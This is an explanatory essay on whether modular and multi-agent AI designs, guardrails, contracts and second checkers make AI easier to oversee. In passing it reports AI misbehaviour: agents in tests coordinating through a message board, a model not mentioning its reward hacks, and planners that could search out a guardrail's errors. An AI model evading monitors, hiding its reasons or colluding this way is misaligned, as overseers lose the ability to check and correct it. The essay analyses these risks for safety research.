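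A more varied team isn't necessarily more accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model and lowered the correlation between agents by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Replacing a strong agent with a weak one also adds mistakes along with variety. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model, while those that used direct messages scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

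Better results have come from a system called ReConcile, whose designers also took inspiration from Minsky. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), different models discuss a question at a "round table" and then vote, with more confident answers counting for more. ReConcile's designers found that using different underlying models was critical to its performance.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Minsky's. An extra agent is worth having if it contributes something the others lack, such as separate evidence, a separate piece of the work or a useful discovery. An agent that makes different mistakes from the others also helps, provided it is about as capable as they are. Another copy of the same agent answering the same question adds very little, no matter how many rounds of discussion follow.

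Minsky's claim was about thousands of simple parts that use different methods for different jobs, while nearly all these experiments compare general-purpose models with other general-purpose models. A single model that can translate a contract, repair a program and plan a holiday may already contain much of the diversity he had in mind. Given the same budget, such a model usually does about as well as a team of its copies, so if its intelligence comes from diversity, most of that diversity is already inside the network.

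## Arguments that AI built from limited parts is easier to oversee

A team of AI agents that works no better than a single agent could still be worth building if people found it easier to oversee. Several researchers have argued that it would be easier, mostly before anyone could test the idea. Some propose dividing AI by task, so that each system does only a bounded job. Others propose separating what a system knows from what it tries to achieve, or having it keep its beliefs and plans in ordinary language.

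### Services instead of agents

Minsky chaired the doctoral committee of Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology (*Reframing Superintelligence*, EA Global talk, 2018). In a 2019 report of the same title, Drexler argues that people could get the benefits of a general AI from a growing collection of services. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and another might develop new services when people want them. Together they could eventually do anything a general agent could, but none of them would need an open-ended goal.

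Drexler thinks AI built from limited services would be safer even if nobody can interpret the networks inside them. Developers can still limit the information a service receives, the actions it can take, and the time and money it may use. In *Role Architectures*, he adds that making a language model behave acceptably in one role is far easier than making it behave well in all possible circumstances.

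Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers have no reason to treat cancer research as a single task. One system could model how tumours respond to drugs, and another could use the results to propose five clinical trials. A third could describe what each trial would mean for patients, and a fourth, trained to predict what people object to, could flag a trial that would enrol patients too ill to consent. An ethics board, which the law already requires, could then reject that trial and approve another. A system for running trials would get a budget and a deadline only after that approval. A plan to kidnap people would have to pass review by both the fourth system and the board, and the system running the trial would have no authority to carry it out.

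Drexler later adapted the idea to language models in *The Open Agency Model*. Several models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and AI agents carry it out in bounded steps. He points out that the models don't need to be specialised, because a very capable general model could fill any of the roles. Unlike Minsky's mental agents, which are limited because they are simple, Drexler's may be limited only by what they are allowed to do, so their limits depend on how well rules and software enforce them.

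People also contribute little to such a plan by choosing it. Choosing one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits about what you want, so choosing from eight conveys at most 3 bits. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* calculated that even choosing from four billion plans would convey only about 32 bits, while the plan itself would contain many thousands. The models therefore determine nearly everything in the plan, and people mostly have a veto. The commenter suggested having people compare revised plans repeatedly, since each comparison can add another bit.

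*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites Minsky as a forerunner and proposes replacing giant models with "societies" of small ones, each specialized in one field. To evaluate a new drug, an orchestrator would send the legal questions to one model and the biochemistry to another, and the models would then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues expect this to make validation easier. But even if the biochemistry model passed every test in its field, the final answer could be wrong because the orchestrator sent it the wrong question. Researchers have also proved that combining parts that are each safe can produce an unsafe system.

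If Drexler is right, the main benefit of dividing AI by task is that people could correct it more easily. They could reject a plan, withdraw a budget or replace a service without overcoming an agent that defends its goals. Responsibility might also be clearer, since identifiable people choose the plans. However, the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed also had clearly defined jobs, and they still placed responsibility elsewhere.

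### Questions small enough to check

Factored cognition applies a similar idea to a single question. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the research organisation Ought developed it in the late 2010s for cases where an AI's answer is too long or difficult for a person to verify. The method is to keep breaking a question into smaller ones until someone who sees only one piece can check it in a few minutes.

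Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a 200-page contract lets the supplier raise its prices. Two hundred helpers, human or AI, each read one page and report any sentence about prices. They find four, and another helper works out what those sentences imply together. The buyer sees the conclusion and the few answers it is based on. If one of those answers looks wrong, the buyer can check what it was based on.

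When a question is split into smaller ones, checking one suspicious branch can take far less work than checking every part. If each question splits into b smaller ones and the splitting goes d levels deep, there are bᵈ questions at the bottom, but following one branch down takes only d steps. With b = 10 and d = 4, a reviewer follows four steps instead of checking 10,000 questions.

Errors that nobody suspects are harder to deal with. That tree contains 11,111 questions in all. If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right and any error spoils the result, the chance that the conclusion is right is

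0.999^11,111 ≈ 1 in 67,000

Real problems usually tolerate more mistakes, since an error about an irrelevant page does no harm. Helpers can also vote on each step. Researchers used voting to complete a million-step task without error, and according to the writer Tomas Pueyo, they did it with an older, cheaper model.

But voting doesn't help when a problem can't be split into parts that can be solved separately. Suppose page 3 of the contract defines "Schedule B amounts" as the prices, and page 140 lets the supplier revise Schedule B amounts at any time. A helper who reads only page 140 sees nothing about prices and reports nothing. Ten more helpers reading only that page would also report nothing, so the buyer would get the wrong answer even though no helper made a mistake.

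One remedy is to collect all the definitions first and give them to every helper. That works for contracts because lawyers know that definitions matter. But if Fodor was right that any fact might turn out to matter, nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. Supporters of factored cognition can reasonably reply that not every problem has to be divisible, as long as enough of the ones people rely on AI for are. Experiments on decomposed questions can test this. If people approve every piece of an answer, and such answers are still wrong as often as undivided ones, then factored cognition doesn't make answers easier to understand in a way that helps oversight.

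### Why people might want agents anyway

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI agents will outcompete tool AIs, which only give people information. Agents act faster because nobody has to approve each step. By Amdahl's law, a trading program that spends half its decision time waiting for human approval can never get more than twice as fast, however fast its own computation becomes. Gwern also expects agents to learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can also choose not to act when acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

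Drexler accepts that the need for speed will favour AI control in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different, because there is more time and mistakes do more harm. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and people can approve in advance how it should respond to an emergency. For example, planners have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an immediate response.

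This is a good argument that people could keep control of strategy without losing much, but it's less convincing as a prediction that they will. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler several times, is sceptical in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He imagines a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and passes it to another to carry out. Once the executive can't improve on either, there is no reason to keep a human in the job. The company could then combine the two systems and tell the result to maximise shareholder value, which would give it an agent with an open-ended goal even though nobody set out to build one.

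A system that only makes plans might also end up in charge. *Tools want to become agents* starts from the idea that the best plan makes the best use of whatever is available. If the most capable thing available is the planning system itself, the best plan may be to put that system in charge. In Drexler's design, people could reject such a plan, but it might well be the best one they are offered.

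A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argues that corporations and ant colonies also have many parts, yet their goals can be very hard to change. A company made up of decent people can still do harm. Having many parts therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole will accept correction.

In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers the worry that services might collude. He would give them competing roles, train them differently and restrict their communication, so that they would have trouble agreeing on a goal that nobody gave them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in January 2025, he likewise argues that people can use systems smarter than themselves without having to trust them.

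Restricting communication may be harder than it sounds. In 2026, agents that were supposed to work independently in OpenAI's tests set up a message board and used it to coordinate (Lu and Bengio 2026, *AI Safety*). Those agents had similar tasks, not competing roles, so the incident doesn't refute Drexler's design. Stronger evidence against it would be a team of differently trained critics, planners and monitors that repeatedly covered for one another or pursued a goal no person had chosen.

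Gwern was right that people would want agents. But Drexler can fairly point out that the most advanced systems now often combine several components, and that many products sold as agents carry out bounded tasks. He says less about what happens when bounded tasks aren't enough. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists when people would still want agents as one of the questions he leaves largely open.

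### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern deep learning, would divide an AI system along a different line. One part would predict what is true or what will happen, without preferring any outcome. A separate part would contain the goals. He calls the design Scientist AI, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

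1. Developers relabel the training data. Most text becomes a record that somebody made a claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true. When it explains why someone claimed X, it must consider whether X is true.
3. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions.
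4. Ordinary computer code, called a scaffold, asks the Predictor questions and proposes actions. A guardrail blocks an action if the Predictor estimates that it is too likely to cause harm.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio illustrates the first two steps with people who say the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what such people write. The Predictor has to find the best explanation for why they wrote it. Roughly,

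odds of flat after = odds before × P(texts if flat)/P(texts if round) × P(measurements if flat)/P(measurements if round)

If the texts are three times as likely on a flat Earth as on a round one, they triple the odds that the Earth is flat. But if measurements of the planet are a million times as likely on a round Earth, they divide those odds by a million. The Predictor concludes that the Earth is round and that these people share a false belief.

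Lu and Bengio give an example of the guardrail at work. A scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chance that it will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. For a harm with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the guardrail blocks the action if

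log-odds of harm (acting) − log-odds of harm (doing nothing) > α

Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% without the patch and 5% with it. The difference is about 1.65, so a guardrail with α = 1 would block the patch. It would also block an action that raised a risk from one in a million to five in a million, which makes it very strict about rare harms.

The safety argument concerns harms that need many coordinated mistakes. If a scheme would have to get 20 harmful actions past the guardrail, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the whole scheme would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a single learned habit, such as underrating any harm that involves computer networks, could let all 20 through. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this:

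P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones that score equally well on the training objective. C is the most that training can increase that share. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing a particular outcome. However, they haven't measured C, and the reassurance depends on C being small.

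Bengio and colleagues state that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents that people build on top of a Predictor. They also say it doesn't establish that the training data contain enough information to recognise every hazard. They list the requirements for relabelling the data but don't give a finished method.

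Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. In July, his nonprofit, LawZero, announced the safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls the work a fundamental shift. So far, the support is mathematical. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described plans to test the idea with smaller models, first as a guardrail for existing agents. A full agent would need about as much computing as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford.

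### From prediction to action

A predictor becomes an agent as soon as something acts on its predictions. A few lines of code are enough to list the possible actions, ask how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best:

chosen action = the action a with the highest P(goal | a)

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI whom Gwern quotes, thought the distinction between tools and agents mattered anyway. Both could work out the best action, but a tool would only display it. That is a real difference in use, but anyone can remove it by changing the last step so that the system carries out the action.

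Bengio agrees, and he plans to build such an agent. He argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that the agent would keep the Predictor's honesty and that the guardrail would check its actions. But a planner that searches hard enough may find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand, and the planner tries 10,000 harmful variants, about ten will get through. The guardrail could also reject any action it is uncertain about, but this helps only if it is uncertain about the harmful actions it would otherwise pass.

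Bengio's other remedy is to use one network for both planning and checking, and to train it so that the planner never gets practice at exploiting the guardrail's errors. This might work, but it gives up some of the original design's appeal, because the planner and the guardrail would share weights and might therefore miss the same problems.

### Designs based on the brain

Other researchers have modelled the separation of knowledge from goals on the brain. In a 2022 paper, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a machine with a learned model of the world and a cost module that scores how undesirable each situation is. The machine imagines several sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest total

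Σₜ [fixed cost(sₜ) + learned cost(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the predicted situation at step t. Engineers would write the fixed cost by hand, and training couldn't change it. The learned cost predicts what the fixed cost will be later on.

A kitchen robot that slices bread might have a cost module with a fixed rule under which a plan's cost rises steeply when the knife would come within half a metre of a person. If someone reaches for the butter, every plan that keeps slicing gets a high cost, so the robot stops. To make it more careful, engineers would only have to change the distance from half a metre to a metre. But the cost module depends on the robot's other parts to recognise people. If they mistake a child in a costume for a large toy, the cost stays low and the robot keeps slicing.

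LeCun responds to such worries by arguing that engineers would improve these safeguards through testing, as they did with jet engines. This argument is more persuasive for kitchen robots than for a system whose first serious mistake might be impossible to undo.

In his 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, the entrepreneur and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins describes the neocortex as roughly 150,000 similar columns that each learn models of objects and vote on what they perceive. He argues that desires such as hunger and the wish to survive come from older parts of the brain, so a machine with only the equivalent of a neocortex would have no goals of its own, just as a map can help you get anywhere but doesn't set the destination. In 2025, a project he had helped to start described Monty, an open-source system based on these columns.

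A machine with no drives would have no basis for deciding what to look at or when to stop. Hawkins accepts that builders will have to supply some goals, but he thinks they can choose safe ones because they won't have to copy the ones evolution produced.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, also divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is largely innate and supplies rewards, but many of a person's goals form in the learning subsystem. For example, nobody is born wanting money. Children learn that it buys things they enjoy, and some adults keep pursuing it long after they have more than they can spend. Byrnes therefore warns that engineers could write every line of a machine's steering subsystem and still not know what goals the machine would develop. In 2025, he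 argued that Sutton and his colleague David Silver hadn't solved this problem in their plan for AI that learns from its own experience.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar objection in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not anyone wants that. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) goes further and treats agency as central to making AI systems more intelligent, because acting on the world helped animals learn. If so, a predictor without goals might be safe but fall behind AI systems that act on the world.

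Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor differs from the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because nobody would train it to achieve outcomes. They argue that if a hidden goal formed anyway, it could do serious harm only by appearing in the Predictor's explanations, where people might see it, or by distorting many safety judgments in the same direction, which training penalises. They concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also accepts that such a system might withhold knowledge, but argues that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence.

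If people could confine an AI system's goals to a small part that they had written themselves, they could predict its behaviour much better and correct it by changing that part. Researchers could test whether the goals are confined in this way by changing the cost module or the scaffold's goal and checking whether behaviour changes to match. If it often didn't, the goals would have to be somewhere else. The case for Scientist AI would also be weaker if a Predictor trained as Bengio proposes made errors about harm that consistently favoured one outcome.

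### Plans in plain words

Goals that form in a learned part would be less worrying if that part had to store them as text. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built on language models come close to doing this, because their beliefs, plans and goals are stored in written form.

One of their examples was a simulated town of 25 characters that Stanford researchers had built. Each character had a memory file. At every step, a program picked out the relevant lines and gave them to a language model, along with a description of what the character could see. The model wrote what the character would do next, and the program added this to the file. Isabella, a character who ran a café, started with a line in her file about wanting to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited customers and decorated the café, and some of the others turned up.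 An overseer could have read her file to find out why she was collecting decorations. To stop the party, the overseer could have deleted the line about wanting to hold it and the plans that followed from that line.

If m is a character's file and o is what the character sees, then apart from some randomness

next action = f(m, o)

where f is the language model, which is the same for everyone. Two characters who see the same thing can therefore behave consistently differently only if their files differ. A plan that takes several steps also has to be in the file somehow, because the model itself remembers nothing from one step to the next. An overseer of a network that stores its memories as lists of numbers has nothing nearly as convenient.

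But the text doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Two shops could give their agents identical files containing the goal "keep customers happy", and one agent might answer questions patiently while the other promises refunds that the shop doesn't give. The difference would come from the models' weights, which nobody can read the way they can read the files.

The words may also leave out the real reason for an action, as when the model in Google's training run didn't mention some of its reward hacks. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argues that overseers would also have to examine the network's internal activity to check that a written plan isn't deceptive. Drexler's essay points out that other components have to carry out the plan, so it must at least be clear about actions, and that people can reject plans with poor explanations. These safeguards work better against obscure plans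 than against misleading ones. For example, "Move the backups to a new supplier on Friday" states the action clearly but leaves out its purpose.

Developers have also changed how they build agents since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made their argument. In 2023, developers usually added memory and planning to a finished language model, so an agent's goals came mostly from the text. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models on the kinds of tasks that agents perform, which is another way that goals can end up in the weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini still hold that language agents can have beliefs and desires, and in 2025 they used this idea to argue that some of these agents may have wellbeing.

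Readable files would mainly help people understand what an agent is doing. They could also help to assign responsibility, because a file can record who gave an instruction and what the agent did in response. To test how much the written goals affect behavior, researchers could rewrite them in some agents' files and leave the other agents' files unchanged. If the agents with rewritten goals behaved mostly as before, or if agents completed projects lasting days that left no trace in their files, an overseer would learn very little from reading the files.

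## What can be proved about systems assembled from checked parts

People who approve an AI system's plans one at a time, or check the small answers that make up a large one, need their conclusions to stay true when the parts work together. Software engineers can sometimes prove that they will, but the proof depends on conditions that AI agents often fail to meet.

### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a part assumes about its inputs (A) and what it guarantees about its outputs whenever A is true (G). If A is false, the part may do anything. As Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) explain in *Learning to divide and conquer*, the appeal is that engineers can check each component of a large system separately, using assumptions about its surroundings in place of the other components.

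*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds and relies on a policy service for authorisation. Suppose a shop writes these contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service | The order number is genuine (A₁) | It reports the correct refund limit for the order (G₁) |
| Refund agent | The limit it receives is correct (A₂) | It never refunds more than that limit (G₂) |

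If both parts meet their contracts, the shop never overpays on a genuine order:

1. Suppose the order number is genuine, so A₁ is true.
2. The policy service meets its contract, so it reports the correct limit and G₁ is true.
3. G₁ implies A₂, because the limit the service reports is the one the agent receives.
4. The refund agent meets its contract, so G₂ is true.

Only step 3 concerns the pair, and we can check it by comparing two written statements, without running anything. If the shop later switches to another policy service that meets the same contract, nobody has to recheck the refund agent. Parnas hoped for the same benefit from modular programs. But if the service reports limits in pence and the agent expects pounds, the shop can pay out up to a hundred times too much even though each part works as its makers intended.

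Parts that depend on each other need a more careful proof. Suppose two agents edit a shared database, and each guarantees to keep its half intact as long as the other half is intact. If both halves are corrupt, neither agent has broken its guarantee, so the guarantees don't prove that the database is intact. The usual remedy is to have each agent guarantee that its half will be intact at step t + 1 if the other half has been intact up to step t. Then if both halves are intact at step 0, they are intact at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on.

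Even for ordinary software, contracts have saved less work than engineers hoped. *You assume, we guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the parts. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tried every way of splitting each program in a set into two parts, and compared the results with checking the program whole. Splitting made larger programs checkable in only a few cases, and those programs were only slightly larger.

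### Where language models strain the proof

Step 2 is the claim that the policy service meets its contract. For a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes prove this for every possible input. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that these proof methods don't transfer directly to AI agents, because people specify an agent's behaviour in prompts and its execution is partly random. Developers can test how often an agent meets its contract, but this gives a success rate instead of a proof.

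Success rates combine badly. If m parts succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and nobody knows how their failures are related, the most anyone can guarantee is

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

If a system needs two parts to succeed and each does so on 95% of jobs, the system is guaranteed to succeed on at least 90%. With four parts at 75%, the guarantee falls to zero, because each part might fail on a different quarter of the jobs. Multiplying the four rates gives 32%, but that assumes the parts fail independently. Measuring how often the parts succeed together narrows the range of possible success rates for the whole system. Using data from a four-stage pipeline, Bhardwaj and colleagues started with measurements of single stages and pairs, then added measurements of three stages at a time, which raised the guaranteed rate from about 25% to 41%. Such measurements require running the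 stages on the same jobs, which is less convenient than checking each part alone.

The success rates may also change when the parts are connected. A refund agent that was right 95% of the time on notes written by staff might do worse on notes written by another model. Step 3 is hard to check if the contracts are in ordinary language. If a research agent guarantees "an accurate summary" and a planning agent assumes "all the relevant facts", no program can establish that the first implies the second, because an accurate summary can leave out a relevant fact.

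A different approach puts the guarantee outside the model. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must submit every tool call with a proof that the call follows the contract, and software checks the proof before the call runs. If the proof is wrong, the call doesn't run and the agent receives an error message it can act on. The guarantee covers any agent, even a badly trained one, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the agent.

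A proof about a system depends on accurate descriptions of the system's tools. If the description of a payment tool omits a fee, a correct proof could still permit an overpayment. The proof also needs rules that a computer can check, and "never mislead a customer" is harder to write as a formal rule than "never refund more than £50".

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

A contract can protect only against dangers that someone has written into it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) examines dangers that no single part poses alone. It represents each ability as a point. Each rule links a set of abilities to the further abilities they enable together, and it applies only when the whole set is present.

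The closure of a set of abilities A, written cl(A), is everything the set can lead to. We compute it by starting with A, adding the results of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome.

Suppose an archive agent can read confidential files (r) and a mail agent can send messages outside the company (s). The forbidden outcome is a leak (f), and there is one rule:

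{r, s} → f

The archive agent alone is safe, because the rule also requires s, so cl({r}) = {r}. The mail agent alone is safe, because the rule also requires r, so cl({s}) = {s}. Put them in one team and the rule takes effect:

cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

Two agents that cannot cause a leak alone can therefore cause one together, which completes the proof. Neither agent has to malfunction. For example, the archive agent might summarise a contract for a colleague, and the mail agent might then send the summary to a supplier who asked about it.

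This can't happen if every rule requires only one ability. Each result then traces back through a chain to a single starting ability, and that ability belongs to one agent or the other, so

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

If neither closure contains a forbidden outcome, their union doesn't either. The danger comes entirely from rules with joint requirements.

Spera concludes that checking components separately can't guarantee the safety of the whole system. This is compatible with the proof about refunds, because that proof also compared the two contracts. A careful contract for the mail agent would include the assumption that the text it receives isn't confidential. The archive agent doesn't guarantee this, so step 3 would fail and reveal the problem before anyone runs the team, but only if somebody thought to write the assumption down.

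Joint requirements are common. In Spera's travel example, an agent can book a flight only after it has both worked out the best price and checked the visa rules. Spera found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of 900 records of tasks that used several tools, taken from two public benchmarks (47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other). These figures count dependencies, most of which are probably harmless. An automated rule identified many of them, and a planned replication on two further benchmarks was still pending.

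Spera concedes that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians and computer scientists had described the same structure in older formalisms, and security researchers have studied for decades how intruders combine individually harmless permissions. The counterexample is deliberately small. Spera's stated contribution is the framework for AI agents and the results about what an auditor can compute in it.

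Checking one proposed team takes little computation. A program keeps a count of each rule's unmet requirements. Whenever an ability appears, the program subtracts one from the count of every rule that requires it, and when a count reaches zero, it adds the abilities that rule produces. With 1,000 abilities and 10,000 rules that have up to three requirements each, this takes at most about 31,000 steps, which a computer can finish in a fraction of a second.

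Listing all the dangerous combinations in advance is much harder. A dangerous combination is minimal if removing any one ability would make it safe. Suppose a theft requires n steps, and either of two abilities is enough for each step. Choosing one ability per step gives at least 2ⁿ minimal combinations. With 20 steps, that is more than a million combinations from 40 abilities. Finding the smallest dangerous combination is also hard when one ability is enough for several steps, because this is the set-cover problem, which has no known method that is always fast.

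An auditor can quickly test whether a given combination of abilities is minimal by removing each ability in turn and recomputing the closure. For a combination of ten abilities, that takes eleven checks. Spera's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, and so hard in the technical sense, therefore goes too far. The practical lesson is to check each team as people assemble it, and again whenever somebody adds a tool, rather than rely on a complete blacklist.

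The framework also has no natural way to represent a safeguard. Adding an ability can only enlarge the closure, so adding a filter that removes confidential text could never make a team safer in the framework. To account for the filter, an auditor would have to rewrite the rule about leaks. No calculation can find a danger if the rule that produces it is missing from the list.

### Checkers that miss the same things

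When nobody can prove that a system is safe, an obvious precaution is to add a second checker. How much it helps depends on whether the two checkers miss the same faults. If each misses a fraction m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults (m = 10%) and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. At ρ = 1 it is 10%, because the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

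When parts tend to fail on the same jobs, an engineer who assumes they fail independently will overestimate the reliability of a backup and underestimate the reliability of a chain, where every part must succeed. For example, a chain of two agents that each succeed 75% of the time completes 56% of jobs if they fail independently, but 75% if they always fail on the same ones.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the trials where at least one failed. The handoff might explain some of these joint failures, since the second agent may build on the first agent's mistake. But replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association between the agents' failures, so sharing a model explains part of it. Once the models differed, choosing them from different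 companies made no significant further difference.

More capable models may share more mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are usually right:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

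Two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. The pair that are both wrong on 5.5% would agree on 91%, which gives κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of the score also uses the models' stated probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The team also had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team corrected for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

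These results come from multiple-choice tests and from models that are now old, and the team couldn't establish that similarity causes the favouritism. Newer evidence is mixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models from different companies overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

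Even with that low overlap, the judges' errors aren't independent. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of items, and overlap is the share of items that both get wrong out of those that at least one gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be about 5%. An overlap of 16% means both are wrong on 2.8% of items, nearly three times the 1% expected from independent judges.

A different model can be a better second reviewer than the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the known errors, and replacing one with a review by a different model raised that to 56.7%. The experiment used only three reviewer models, so some of the gain may come from one reviewer being more capable.

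Variety can't make up for weak checkers, though. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The gain is small because, by the formula, lowering ρ by 0.1 when each checker misses 20% of faults reduces the joint miss rate by only 0.1 × 0.16, or 1.6 percentage points. A slightly less accurate partner can cancel that out.

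Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two checkers share errors. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, both have accepted something false. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. The method misses any case where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because someone without the answers can't distinguish this from both models being right.

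### Accidents without a broken part

Long before engineers used AI, they built backups that failed along with the parts they were backing up. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring in case the first failed. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reports that the first ring's failure led to the second's, and that confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

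The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties he blamed. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. Together they let small failures combine and spread before operators understand what is happening.

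Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, or "normal", and that people shouldn't build the ones whose accidents would be catastrophic. He argued that safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966 part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies system safety, agrees with Perrow that interactions cause accidents, but she argues that accidents can happen without anything failing, which his definition rules out. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although every component worked as specified. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief, normal signal. The software was designed to treat signals from the legs as a sign of landing,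 so it shut down the engines too early. In contract terms, the software assumed that a signal meant the craft was on the ground, but the legs did not guarantee that.

But Leveson rejects the claim that such accidents are inevitable. Perrow considered only adding backups as a way to make a system safer, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, restricted the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

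The historical record doesn't fit Perrow's theory well either. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

Leveson has the better argument about whether safer designs are possible, but it is less certain that people will choose them. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineers build tightly coupled systems because these often do more and run more efficiently. People building agent teams face the same temptation, since an assistant that can both read a company's files and write to its customers is more useful than one that can do only one.

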